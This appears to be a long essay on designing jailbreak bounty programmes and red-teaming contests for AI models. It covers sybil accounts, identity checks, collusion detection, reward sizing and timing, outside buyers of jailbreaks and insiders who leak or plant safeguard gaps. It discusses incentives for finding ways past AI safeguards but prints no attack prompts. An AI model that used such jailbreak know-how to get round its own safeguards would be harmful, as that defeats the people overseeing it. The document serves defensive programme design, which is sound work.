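Extra attempts are worth more when each one has a small chance of success. In spring 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, Ana would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a 97% chance in 100 attempts spread over five accounts.

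When a program does the grading, the easiest remedy is to allow unlimited attempts and recheck winning answers before paying. When people do the grading, the host needs to limit reports, but it can make verification more useful than an extra account by giving verified finders a higher limit. Code4rena raises the limit from two reports to ten when a finder with a moderately good record is verified. Ana would need five unverified accounts to match that, each with its own record of valid reports.

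A second account can also claim a second newcomer bonus. Gray Swan's spring contest, *agent red teaming*, offered $100 to each of the first 50 new users who broke a model. Anyone who had succeeded during an earlier competition was ineligible and could collect the bonus only by posing as someone new. The host can prevent this by comparing each claimant's payment details with those of past participants.

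A minimum payout can also discourage people from using multiple accounts. Under Gray Swan's rules for its 2025 DEF CON contest, participants could collect a prize only if their total winnings exceeded $100, and smaller sums rolled over to future contests. Someone who won $75 on each of four accounts could not withdraw any of the $300.

The spring contest also gave away five laptops, and a promotional post, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, offered better chances to entrants who invited friends. Without checks, an invented friend would presumably have counted as much as a real one. A host that wants referrals can limit credit to friends who later earn a reward.

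Bans give people another reason to open a spare account. Gray Swan's relaunched Arena requires a person to direct each AI agent in a test. Kahn reports that if the company catches someone ignoring an agent's misbehaviour, it bars them from that competition and future ones. If the company banned only the username, the person could register again under a new one. A host that ties the ban to payment details can stop a banned person from collecting money under a new name, without having to check anyone's identity at registration.

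Someone might apply twice to get free use of a model for other work. Anthropic gives accepted participants in its biology bounty free use of its most advanced model, with the safeguards in place, and restricts them to authorised testing. A host can give each accepted participant a fixed usage allowance and withdraw access from anyone who uses the model for unrelated tasks.

Ana might also use a second account to hide her failures. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the mobile industry's trade association, uses success rates to break some ties. Suppose Ana tries 20 prompts and five work, a rate of 25%. If she tested all 20 on a spare account and repeated only the five successes on her main one, her rate could reach 100%. GSMA's next tie-breaker is the time of the last success. Using only that tie-breaker would remove the reason to hide failures, but it would reward speed.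 In an ongoing bounty, a finder might open a new account to escape a poor record, so Code4rena gives new accounts the same limit as accounts with the worst records.

Second accounts can also spoil research. Contestants in Gray Swan's *machine in the middle* had to complete a survey to be eligible for prizes, and the survey helped the company measure gains in skill. An expert with a second account would distort that measurement by looking like an unusually talented beginner.

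### Five levels of checking

If the host can't remove the gain from using several accounts by changing a rule, it has to check that accounts belong to different people. The costs below are rough judgements because they depend heavily on the programme's size.

| Check | Cost to the host | Cost to the finder | What it stops | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Almost nothing | A minute | Careless or automated sign-ups | Hardly anyone |
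| Account on an outside platform | Little | Minutes for a new account, years for an established one | Casual second accounts, and most others if the host requires a history | People the platform doesn't serve, and newcomers if the host requires a history |
| Payment and tax details | Secure storage, and staff time to compare details | Loss of privacy, and sometimes a delay | Several accounts that pay the same person | People who cannot legally or practically receive payment, and some pseudonymous researchers |
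| Identity document | A provider's fee, and help for people whose checks fail | A few minutes, and a greater loss of privacy | Most accounts in invented names | People without a suitable document, many pseudonymous researchers, and minors unless a guardian can act for them |
| Application with references | Staff time for every applicant | An hour or more, then a wait | Most invented people, and real people who are unsuitable | People without contacts or credentials |

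These checks reveal a second account only if someone compares the details. Code4rena collects tax information before it pays any award, but uses it only for sanctions compliance and tax reports. Its staff can't see names or addresses in their daily work. It makes exceptions for subpoenas and for inquiries based on compelling evidence of serious misconduct. This protects finders' privacy, but it makes the tax forms more useful for confirming that a suspected account is a duplicate than for finding duplicates in the first place.

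The timing of a check matters because many entrants will never win anything. For contests starting on or after 23 March 2026, Code4rena asks finders to verify their identity once their lifetime earnings pass $1,000, and withholds further payouts until they do. An outside provider examines the documents, usually within a few minutes. A team's total includes what its members have earned separately, so if two members have earned $400 and $600, their team's next award triggers a check on every member. Without that rule, people could form a new team whenever they neared the limit.

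Checking documents only at payout still deters pseudonymous finders who don't want a company to know their legal names. Code4rena uses a lighter check to let established researchers skip its newcomer limits. A researcher ranked in the top 50 on any of three rival platforms can ask for this exemption and confirm the request from the GitHub account linked to that ranking. This shows that the person controls a reputation that probably took years to build, without revealing a name. An AI host could use the same test for entry and leave identity documents to a payment provider, so that the people judging reports never learn who the finder is.

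Hosts differ on whether minors may take part. A 2025 version of Gray Swan's general rules requires participants to be at least 18. Code4rena accepts participants as young as 13 if a parent or guardian agrees to the terms, takes responsibility for the minor and handles the tax and identity checks. Microsoft's rules for a prompt-injection contest also provide for entrants whose parent or guardian must act for them. An adults-only rule is easier to defend for a biology bounty, where participants handle dangerous material, than for a contest about hijacking a simulated shopping agent, where it would exclude some capable teenagers.

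The host has less choice about sanctions. Gray Swan's 2025 rules prohibited participation from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba, and Code4rena excludes anyone under sanctions or in an embargoed jurisdiction. But researchers excluded for these reasons can find the same jailbreaks as anyone else. If its lawyers agree, the host should at least accept unpaid reports from them, because otherwise it may first learn of a flaw when somebody posts it online.

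### Open contests, applications and invitations

Gray Swan's public contests are open to any eligible adult but allow only one account per person. Open entry brings in a lot of testing. The spring 2025 contest covered 22 models and 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, and Gray Swan paid out $171,800, or less than $3 per success. Many of those successes were probably variations on the same ideas, so the cost per distinct flaw must have been much higher. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls such contests a unique way to assess security under adversarial pressure.

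Open entry also admits talented people whom a selection panel might miss. Gray Swan's chief executive said the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, and told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. Selecting entrants by affiliation and experience would not have favoured either of them.

Applicants to OpenAI's biology programme fill in a form with their name, affiliation and experience. They must already have a ChatGPT account, and applications are rolling. Anthropic also takes rolling applications, then invites the people it accepts through HackerOne, so its programme is more open than an invitation-only one. Participants must use their HackerOne email alias to create the account they test from. This links the application, the HackerOne account and the model access, so a second account would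 need a second successful application.

Selecting participants takes staff time but leaves far fewer accounts to compare. If 400 people apply and each application takes 15 minutes to read, the host spends 100 hours, or two and a half hours for each of the 40 people it accepts. Forty participants make 780 possible pairs, whereas an open contest with 1,000 accounts has 499,500.

A host can also invite people based on their results. Code4rena limits some contests, mostly those that review fixes, to selected finders, and may offer places to the three highest-ranked finders from the original audit who respond in time. Gray Swan runs private arenas for AI developers, sometimes using models without safeguards, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. The new public Arena offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Kahn reports that the company may invite top performers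 to join its real-world testing work.

Choosing participants by their results in open contests seems better than either open entry or an application form alone. A host could run the contests on tasks that are safe to publish and use the results to select people for its biology programme. A strong record would count for as much as a university post, and a person who split their successes between two accounts would have a weaker record on each. Gray Swan's weekly Proving Ground already gives people a reason to keep one account, because it adds points, streaks and skill labels to a public profile that employers can see.

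Hosts often threaten disqualification. Gray Swan did so for "sock-puppets" at DEF CON, and Code4rena can close a cheat's accounts and withhold any awards. But no AI contest is publicly known to have disqualified someone for using several accounts. Hosts may be handling such cases privately or failing to detect them, and outsiders can't tell which. Finders therefore have little evidence of how likely a cheat is to be caught.

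### Friends, teams and shared findings

If Ana gives Ben her jailbreak to submit, Ben will pass every identity check because his passport is genuine and the payment account is his own. Any evidence of collusion has to come from what they submit and how they produced it.

Much of this sharing is honest teamwork, and team registration lets people declare it. Code4rena treats several reports of one flaw from the same team as a single report and sends the team one payment. It doesn't track which member found what, so the members must agree how to divide the money. Everyone who contributes must register and accept the terms, which rules out passing work to an outsider.

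Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, a 2026 contest to predict which benchmark questions AI systems will answer correctly, requires each team to be approved before it can enter. Teams must give every member's name, affiliation, email address and platform accounts, and each person may join only one team. A bounty also needs the one-team rule, because otherwise Ben could report a jailbreak with Ana's team and then again with Chidi's. The rule should also cover solo entries. Code4rena's submission form lets a team member file either alone or for the team, so a host with a similar form should count the member and the team as one finder when their reports describe the same flaw.

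Registration works only if people have a reason to register. Under an equal split, two friends earn more from one flaw by entering separately than as a team. A sybil-proof payout rule removes that advantage.

Hosts also ban sharing jailbreaks during a contest. Gray Swan's general rules prohibit participants from discussing jailbreaks until it has awarded all the prizes, and several of its contests extended the ban to 30 days after the event. Private messages make such a ban hard to enforce, and contestants may not agree on what it covers. In *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*, a personal account of Gray Swan's 2024 championship, Croft recalls contestants sharing tips and troubleshooting advice on Discord but doesn't say that anyone passed on a working jailbreak. A clear rule would allow technical help and discussion of published methods but ban sharing any unpublished prompt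 that works in the contest.

Code4rena deters careless sharing by rejecting all reports that appear to be direct copies of one another. This could be unfair to someone whose report was copied without permission. An AI host could make an exception for the original author if its dated records show who developed the prompt.

More careful colluders will reword their reports, so the host should also look for accounts that repeatedly report the same flaws. The rarity of those flaws matters more than the number of matches. Suppose a contest has 1,000 accounts and Ana reports three easy flaws, each of which 40% of contestants find. If everyone works independently, about 64 of the other accounts (6.4%) will report all three. If only 2% of contestants find each flaw, a given account has an 8 in a million chance of reporting all three, so a match deserves a closer look.

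Real finders are less independent than this. Two people who specialise in encoding tricks, or who read the same article that week, will find many of the same flaws. Overlap is therefore a reason to investigate but not enough to punish anyone. The host can ask both people how they reached the result and check their answers against its logs of earlier attempts. Someone who developed a jailbreak will usually have tried several versions that failed, while someone who received it from a friend may have succeeded on the first try.

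### When a test flags honest finders

Tests for linked accounts make mistakes, and when sybils are rare, most of the accounts flagged can be honest. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 accounts in a contest are sybils, and that a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest accounts. It would flag 18 sybils and 49 honest accounts, so only 27% of the flagged accounts would be sybils. A host that banned every flagged account would mostly punish honest finders.

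Accounts held by different people can look linked for ordinary reasons. Siblings may share a computer, and students in the same laboratory may share a network and favourite techniques. At Gray Swan's DEF CON contest, many entrants probably used the same conference network.

The host can reduce the number of false accusations in several ways, as the following hypothetical figures show.

| Approach | Sybils flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Flags that are correct |
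|---|---|---|---|
| Original test on all 1,000 accounts | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Stricter test that catches 30% of sybils and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Original test, then a second independent test with the same error rates | 16 | 2 | 87% |
| Original test on 60 accounts due a payment, 10 of them sybils | 9 | 2 or 3 | 78% |

The stricter test catches only 30% of sybils, but under either Code4rena's formula or an equal split, that is enough to deter a cheat who has one rival and would lose the payment for the flaw if caught. A host using either rule could therefore choose the stricter test and accuse about one honest person instead of 49, though the test may not deter cheats in larger groups.

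A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, siblings who share a computer may also share a payment account, so checking for both would flag them twice. The last approach, checking winners, relies on cheats being more common among winners than among all entrants. That seems likely in a contest where money is the only reason to have a second account. This approach also gives the host fewer people to check.

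Even with these improvements, some flags will be wrong, so the host's first response should be reversible. The host can hold the payment and ask for an identity document or a short video call. If the evidence remains unclear, it can treat the linked accounts as one finder when it divides the reward. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chidi honestly report a $10,000 flaw and share the reward equally. If the host wrongly treats Ana and Ben as one person, each of them receives $2,500 instead of $3,333. This is unfair, but it harms them far less than losing the whole payment and being banned.

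A ban should require stronger evidence, such as proof that one person controls both accounts, and more than one person should approve the ban. When a Code4rena judge recommends penalising a finder for misconduct other than spam, two other judges must agree, and staff then review the evidence.

Anyone facing a penalty needs to know which accounts the host thinks they control and what kind of evidence links those accounts, but not the exact measurements or the other person's private details. The appeal can follow the same procedure as an appeal over duplicate reports, with payments to the rest of the group on hold until it ends.

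The host can also use appeals to estimate how often the test flags people wrongly. If 30 of the 67 flagged finders in the first example prove that they are separate people, at least 30 of the flags, or about 45%, were wrong. The true figure may be higher, because some honest finders will leave without appealing.

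## Setting the size and timing of rewards

After deciding how to divide a reward, a host must decide how large it should be and when to change it. The advertised figure can mislead both the host and finders, because finders care about how much they are likely to earn from a week of work.

### What a reward is worth to a finder

Before Ana starts looking for a jailbreak, she can estimate her return as

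f × n × a × R − c

where f is her chance of finding a flaw that meets the win condition, n is the chance that nobody has reported it already, a is the chance that the host accepts it, R is the reward and c is the value of her time. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, use a simpler version, in which the expected payoff is the chance of finding another bug times its reward.

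Suppose Ana plans to spend 50 hours on the search and values her time at $80 an hour, so c is $4,000. She thinks she has a 20% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The table shows her average return under different conditions.

| Programme | Reward | Chance the flaw is new | Chance of acceptance | Average earnings | After the cost of her time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duplicate rate, clear rubric | $50,000 | 60% | 90% | $5,400 | +$1,400 |
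| Many duplicates, clear rubric | $50,000 | 30% | 90% | $2,700 | −$1,300 |
| Ordinary duplicate rate, unclear rubric | $50,000 | 60% | 50% | $3,000 | −$1,000 |
| Many duplicates, unclear rubric | $50,000 | 30% | 50% | $1,500 | −$2,500 |
| Few duplicates, clear rubric | $25,000 | 90% | 90% | $4,050 | +$50 |

The $25,000 programme is a better use of Ana's time than three of the four $50,000 programmes. In the programme with many duplicates and an unclear rubric, she would break even only if the reward exceeded $133,000, and rewriting the rubric would cost much less than raising the reward that far.

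Even in the best case, Ana has about an 11% chance of being paid anything. A salaried researcher with a free week might accept those odds, but someone who lives on bounties may prefer a smaller reward with a better chance of payment. Finders also work for reputation. According to the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, reputation partly substitutes for cash, so a host can pay less if it gives credible public recognition. A private biology programme can offer little public recognition, so it should expect to pay more.

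The value of f also changes as a programme ages. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch, then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme would receive about a quarter as many discoveries in week 32 as in week 1. Rewards for later bugs were higher on average, but not by enough to offset the lower chance of finding one, and researchers moved to newer programmes.

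### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Google's main bounty programme provides the best evidence on whether larger rewards bring in better reports. After barely changing its rewards since 2013, Google raised the maximum from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024, but left some rewards for low-priority products unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July. Their data covered 957 distinct bugs from 487 researchers in 2023 and 2024, excluding those from special grants or live events.

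They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means paying 10% more brings in 10% more bugs.

| Type of bug | Bugs per month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 before, 48.3 after | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 5.6 more than before | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
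| High merit (reports of exceptional quality) | 1.5 before, 5.7 after | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Tier 0 (in products where a flaw has global impact) | 0.33 before, 3.33 after | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Across all bugs, the average payment rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, while the number of bugs rose by 37%. By these figures, Google's monthly bill went from about $53,000 to $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in bugs, each of the 13 extra bugs a month cost about $11,500, because Google also paid more for the bugs it would have received anyway. Google got much better value from Tier 0. It had received so few of these bugs before that nearly all the extra money went to new ones, at about $17,600 each.

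However, the Tier 0 result is based on few bugs. The monthly rates correspond to about 6 bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it, so the interval is wide. The interval for high-merit reports extends below 1, so their number may have grown more slowly than the payments.

Higher rewards did not attract noticeably more new researchers. A few newcomers were unusually productive, while veterans accounted for much of the rise in high-value bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across bugs while using Google's products for other reasons and respond little to the size of the reward. A smaller group of professionals does respond, and can switch between targets or companies. The share of bugs in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell by about half, so some of the extra work on valuable targets probably replaced work on ordinary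 ones.

Whether the rewards caused these changes is less certain. A test for a sudden jump in all bugs in July 2024 estimated 13 extra a month, but the 95% interval ran from −2.5 to 28.6. The evidence for a jump in Tier 0 bugs was stronger. The overall increase disappeared when Wang and colleagues excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme in October 2024, but the rise in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained. They also couldn't measure how many bugs there were to find, or rule out changes in what outside buyers offered.

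At two Google programmes that left their rewards unchanged, the average payment still rose by 76% and the number of bugs by 11%. Average payments evidently depend on which bugs people happen to report as well as on the reward table, so any elasticity based on them is less reliable.

Bug counts kept growing in 2025, but high-value reports seemed to taper off later that year. By then other companies had raised their rewards and many finders were using AI tools, so the later figures are weak evidence about the effect of the July 2024 increase.

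### Why jailbreaks may respond differently

Google raised its rewards when its competitors were not making major changes to theirs, so some of the productive newcomers may have moved from other companies' programmes. If every AI developer doubled its jailbreak reward at once, finders would not have that reason to move, and the response could be much smaller.

A higher reward can also lead finders to submit variants of old techniques. Google removed duplicates before counting bugs, but if an AI host's test for duplicates is weak, doubling the reward could double the effort people put into disguising those techniques as new.

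Google's programme was open to everyone, but a biology programme admits people by application, so a higher reward can't bring in a professional whose application is still pending. Many people who jailbreak models do it for fun, and they may resemble Google's incidental researchers more than its professionals.

These differences suggest that a host should try a higher reward for a narrow, valuable category before raising all rewards. The Google study also found the strongest response in that kind of category. But the host can't assume an elasticity of 7, or even of 1, for universal jailbreaks.

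### Choosing what each result earns

A reward table can rank flaws by severity. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* recommends that the reward for a severe flaw rise with the harm an attack would cause and the amount attackers would gain. For a minor flaw, the paper's model sets the reward at half the expected cost of users discovering it. If a minor flaw has a 20% chance of costing the host $10,000, the expected cost is $2,000 and the reward should be $1,000.

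The advice on severe flaws is hard to apply to a biology jailbreak, because nobody can reliably estimate the harm. The host can instead start from the finder's costs. Ana breaks even at about $37,000 in the first row of her table, so a smaller reward would probably not persuade someone like her to begin.

Severity alone also doesn't distinguish a jailbreak that gets the model to answer one dangerous question from one that gets it to answer all five on the host's list. If the full reward is $50,000, the host could pay $10,000 for each question answered, or pay more for each additional one.

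| Questions answered | Equal steps | Increasing steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| 4 | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| 5 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

With equal steps, five narrow techniques that each answer one question earn as much as a universal jailbreak. With increasing steps they earn $10,000 in total, which better reflects how much less general they are. The increasing scale also removes the reward for splitting a broad technique into narrow ones, but it creates a reason to present separate techniques as one. If Ana has one technique that answers two questions and an unrelated one that answers the other three, she earns $26,000 for separate reports and $50,000 if she can pass them off as a single technique. A host that uses this scale therefore needs to enforce its definition of one technique, for example by requiring a single prompt.

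Partial awards are useful because a finder who falls short of the full reward still earns something. Suppose Ana has a further 30% chance of finding a technique that answers exactly three questions. With the same 60% and 90% chances of being new and accepted, the $18,000 award adds $2,916 to her average earnings. The host could add the same amount by raising the full reward by $27,000. Both changes cost the host the same on average, but partial awards also bring in reports of narrower weaknesses and make Ana's income less variable. They will probably also increase the number of reports the host has to check.

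This works only if finders can count on the award. OpenAI decides at its own discretion how much to pay for partial wins in its biology programme. If Ana thinks there is a one in three chance that a host will pay the $18,000, she values the offer at only $972. A host that intends to pay anyway gets more effort for the same money if it publishes its payout scale.

If only the first finder can win a prize, everyone else loses their reason to continue once someone wins it, even if the model has other serious flaws. Such a prize may suit a short demonstration contest, but a standing programme should offer the reward for each new technique.

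### How much discretion to keep

Google publishes maximum amounts and lets reviewers decide the actual payment based on the attack's limitations and the quality of the report. After the July 2024 increase, the average Tier 0 payment was $16,626, about a sixth of the $101,010 maximum. Much of that gap is justified, since the maximum applies only to the worst kind of attack. But a finder who bases a decision on the published maximum will overestimate the likely payment.

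The gap between the reward paid and the advertised maximum was wider in one OpenAI case. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats, when the advertised maximum was $100,000.

OpenAI's November 2026 changes made payments in its security programme easier to predict. Help Net Security reported that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also added bonuses that multiply the base amount. Punto Informatico lists multipliers of 1.30 for flaws in recent features and 1.15 for high-quality reports. The advertised total of about $172,000 implies another multiplier of 1.15 for the highest loyalty tier, because $100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

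Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's example of an attack that takes over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward for reporting it would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The higher figure includes all three bonuses on a base of $30,000. A newcomer who sends an ordinary report about an older feature would get none of them and earn at most $30,000.

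The quality bonus gives Ana a reason to spend another day on a reliable demonstration. The loyalty bonus rewards people for keeping all their reports on one account, which discourages second accounts. But it could also encourage a newcomer to file through an established friend. If Ben let Ana claim a $30,000 flaw he had discovered, a 15% loyalty bonus would give them an extra $4,500 to share. The host could limit this by paying the bonus only when it can confirm from its logs that the account holder developed the attack.

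OpenAI has not reported any effect from these changes or from doubling the universal-jailbreak reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. In Ana's example, the doubling would turn an average loss of $1,300 into a gain of $1,400, so it could plausibly matter. But OpenAI made the biology programme permanent and moved it to a newer model at the same time, so outsiders would struggle to isolate the effect of the larger reward even if the company published the number of jailbreaks before and after. The effects of the November changes would also be hard to separate, since OpenAI introduced the bonuses and the higher ranges together.

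### Waiting for a better price

Raising rewards encourages new work, but it also gives anyone who expects the increase a reason to delay a report. Suppose Ana already has a jailbreak worth $25,000 and expects the reward to double in three months. Waiting earns her more on average if the jailbreak has more than a 50% chance of still being new and working when the increase takes effect.

If Ana has a 10% chance each month of losing the jailbreak, it survives three months with a probability of 0.9³, or 73%. Waiting then earns her $36,450 on average, so she will probably hold on to it. At 25% a month, the chance of survival falls to 42% and the average to $21,094, so she should file now. At the 10% risk, waiting is still worthwhile even if the increase has only a 50% chance of happening, because she would earn about $27,300 on average. While she waits, the public has no protection from anyone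 else who finds the jailbreak.

Hosts can rarely detect when a finder delays a report to wait for a higher reward, because only the finder knows when the discovery happened. But a finder who waits risks someone else disclosing the bug first. In Positive Technologies' *Kernel-hack-drill and a new approach to exploiting CVE-2024-50264 in the Linux kernel*, a researcher describes setting aside a bug in Linux, the operating system, because it looked too hard to exploit. By the time the researcher returned to it in autumn 2024, Kim and Lee had disclosed it and used it to win $81,337 in kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for attacks on Linux. The researcher had not been waiting for a higher reward, but someone who was would have run the same risk.

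In November, OpenAI reduced the temptation to hold back reports until rewards rise. It applied its new security rewards to reports it had not yet paid for, and promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days if the new ranges would have given more. A finder who expects an increase within a month can therefore file immediately without losing money. A longer period would protect more reports but cost more. If a host awards $50,000 a month and then doubles its rewards, a 30-day top-up costs $50,000 and a 90-day one costs $150,000. In its July announcement, OpenAI applied the higher amount to GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6, but did not promise a top-up to people it had already rewarded.

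Temporary promotions can also lead finders to hold back reports. When OpenAI raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, it also offered extra bonuses until 30 April, according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*. A deadline like that gets finders to report sooner, but if promotions recur every spring, finders will start saving flaws for them in winter. To prevent this, the host can announce promotions without warning and at irregular intervals, or extend them to recent reports, as with a permanent increase.

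### Rewards that rise or fall over time

Some economists have proposed rewards that rise automatically. Ozment's *Bug Auctions* describes a reward that starts at a minimum, grows until someone claims it and then resets. The rising reward compensates finders as the remaining bugs get harder to find, and the host never pays much more than it needs to. Finders compete by deciding how long to wait, as in an auction where the price changes until someone bids.

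Suppose the reward has reached $30,000 and grows by $2,500 a month. Ana should wait another month only if the chance that someone else claims it in that time is below about 7.7%. At $50,000, the limit drops to about 4.8%, so waiting becomes harder to justify as the reward grows. But if she believes that nobody else is close, she may still wait a long time. That delay is acceptable for a minor bug in unreleased software, but not for a jailbreak that gets a publicly available model to help people make weapons.

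A declining reward has the opposite effect. The host might pay $50,000 in the first month after a model's release, $45,000 in the second and $40,000 in the third. Ana would lose money by waiting, and finders would search most in the dangerous early weeks. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* supports this pattern, since its best reward for severe flaws falls as testing reduces the risk that any remain. However, flaws also become harder to find. If discoveries have fallen to a quarter of their initial rate and the host has halved the reward, a finder's average earnings might be an eighth of what they were at launch, based on Maillart and colleagues' average, and few people would keep looking.

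The best compromise is probably a modest launch bonus followed by a steady reward, but a finder might still save a jailbreak for the next launch. With a 30% bonus, waiting is worthwhile if the jailbreak has more than a 77% chance of surviving until then, which is likely only when the launch is close. The host can reduce this incentive when it reruns its archive on the new model. It can test recently reported techniques before adding specific fixes for them, and pay the bonus to the original finders of those that work.

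A closing date can also force people to decide whether to report what they have found. OpenAI stopped accepting jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 on 27 July 2026, 18 days after it announced the higher reward. Anyone with a jailbreak that worked only on that model had to file by then or lose the chance of a reward. But someone who finds one after that date has no financial reason to report it, even if customers still use the model.

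### Claiming priority without disclosing the flaw

Dated submissions let a host settle who reported first, but they can make waiting safer if a finder can secure a date without revealing anything. Suppose Ana could register a cryptographic hash of her jailbreak and keep her claim to the reward indefinitely. She could then wait for the reward to rise without worrying that Ben would report the jailbreak first.

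Google limits this protection in kernelCTF. A finder with an unpatched bug first proves that the attack works on a test system, without giving Google the technical details. For the next seven days, the finder is protected if somebody else submits the same bug. Google designed the rule to avoid receiving the details before a patch is public. Most AI hosts want the reverse, but the short limit would suit them too. A finder could take a few days to complete a careful report, and the claim would expire if the full report did not arrive. The drawback is that a dangerous jailbreak might stay open for up to a week longer.

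A finder can also claim an early place by filing a deliberately weak version of a technique. Ana could submit a version that answers three questions, collect $18,000, and later submit the full version for $50,000. If the host paid both, she would earn $68,000 for one technique. As with variants of a partly fixed jailbreak, the host should pay only for the improvement, or $32,000, even if Ben files the stronger version. This could be unfair to an independent finder whose work overlaps with Ana's, so the host should subtract the earlier payment only when its duplicate test shows that both reports use the same technique.

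### Selling to someone else

A finder can also sell a flaw to an outside buyer. Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues (2017) argue in *Enter the Hydra* that hackers often sell or exploit serious bugs instead of claiming bounties, and that no rigorous principles guide bounty amounts. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* similarly argues that the people a firm invites to its bounty program may attack the system themselves if the reward is too low. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers, companies that buy flaws for resale, tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties, but only for a much narrower range of bugs.

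There is less public evidence about what anyone would pay for a jailbreak. Many finders would refuse any offer for one that helps with biological weapons, and a buyer might cheat them or report them to the police. A host therefore doesn't need to match every outside offer. Matching one may not prevent a sale anyway, because a finder could sell a copy of the prompt and then report it to the host. In that case, a quick fix protects the public better than a larger reward.

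Reliable payment also helps the official programme compete with outside buyers. Suppose Ana has finished a jailbreak and knows of a buyer who offers $20,000. With a 60% chance that the jailbreak is new and a 90% chance of acceptance, the programme's $50,000 reward is worth $27,000 to her on average. If an unclear rubric reduces her chance of acceptance to 50%, the reward is worth $15,000, which is less than the buyer's offer. Maillart and colleagues recommend reducing the uncertainty in bug sales so that researchers have less reason to use the black market.

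HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* models the market for undisclosed software flaws and concludes that price alone does not control it. The paper recommends rewarding people for tools and techniques that help defenders find flaws, as a more efficient way to reduce the stock available to attackers. An AI host could pay separately for a program that finds a whole family of jailbreaks, provided the host could keep the program secure.

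Breidenbach and colleagues propose a way to make reporting a flaw attractive before it has much value to an attacker. Their system runs several independently written versions of a smart contract. An attack that works on only one version makes the results differ, so the system can detect the flaw and pay a reward while the money remains safe. An AI host could do something similar by paying for a technique that gets past one safeguard while another still blocks the answer. An outside buyer who wants dangerous information would have little use for such a technique, but the host would learn about a weakness before someone completed the attack. However, the host would have to reveal which safeguard failed, which would also help anyone trying to defeat the rest.

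### Insiders who leak or plant flaws

Large rewards are especially tempting to people who already know where the flaws are. Doubling the jailbreak reward from $25,000 to $50,000 raises Ana's average earnings by only $2,700 in the first row of her table, because she has about an 11% chance of success. An employee who can copy an unpaid finding and is nearly certain of collecting would gain almost the full extra $25,000.

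HackerOne discovered this kind of abuse by one of its own employees in 2022. The Stack reported that the employee had access to customers' vulnerability reports from 4 April to 23 June and contacted seven customers outside the platform to seek additional bounties for flaws that other people had reported. The employee collected money "in a handful of disclosures", according to Vumetric's *Rogue HackerOne employee steals bug reports to sell on the side* (2022).

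Genuine duplicates are common, so a second report of the same flaw does not usually look suspicious, which helped the scheme. One customer doubted that the duplicate it received was a coincidence and alerted HackerOne on 22 June. HackerOne identified a likely suspect within 11 hours of receiving the customer's detailed concerns, cut off the employee's access within a day and later dismissed the employee. Another company, Sage, told The Stack that it had required the person to report through HackerOne and paid nothing because the flaw turned out to be a duplicate.

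Sage's response points to a simple safeguard, which is to require every payable report to enter one system so the host can compare it with earlier reports and see which came first. This protects against someone who copies a report after it arrives, but not against an employee who learns of a flaw internally and gives it to an outsider before anyone else files it. The host's list of known issues helps with such leaks, as long as staff add new flaws promptly.

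The host should also record who opens each report and limit access to people who need it. This will not stop everyone, since the HackerOne employee needed the data for daily work, according to the company's technical chief. Some graders could score answers without seeing the prompts that produced them, but someone else would then have to check that the dangerous facts came from the model and not the finder.

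Conflict-of-interest rules should bar employees, contractors, judges and platform staff from collecting rewards on systems they work with, directly or through someone else. The ban might continue for six months after they leave. It would exclude some of the people best able to find flaws, so the host should still accept their reports but not pay for them. Judges should also declare close ties to finders and not judge those finders' reports. This may be difficult in a biology programme where most specialists know one another.

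A planted flaw is harder to recognise than a copied report. An engineer who adjusts a filter could leave a gap and tell a friend how to use it, and the gap might look like an ordinary mistake. Requiring a second person to approve changes makes this harder but slows updates. For large rewards, the host can also compare the finder's logged attempts with the safeguard's change history, and ask questions if the finder went straight to an obscure gap introduced a few days earlier.

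## Handling large numbers of weak or machine-written reports

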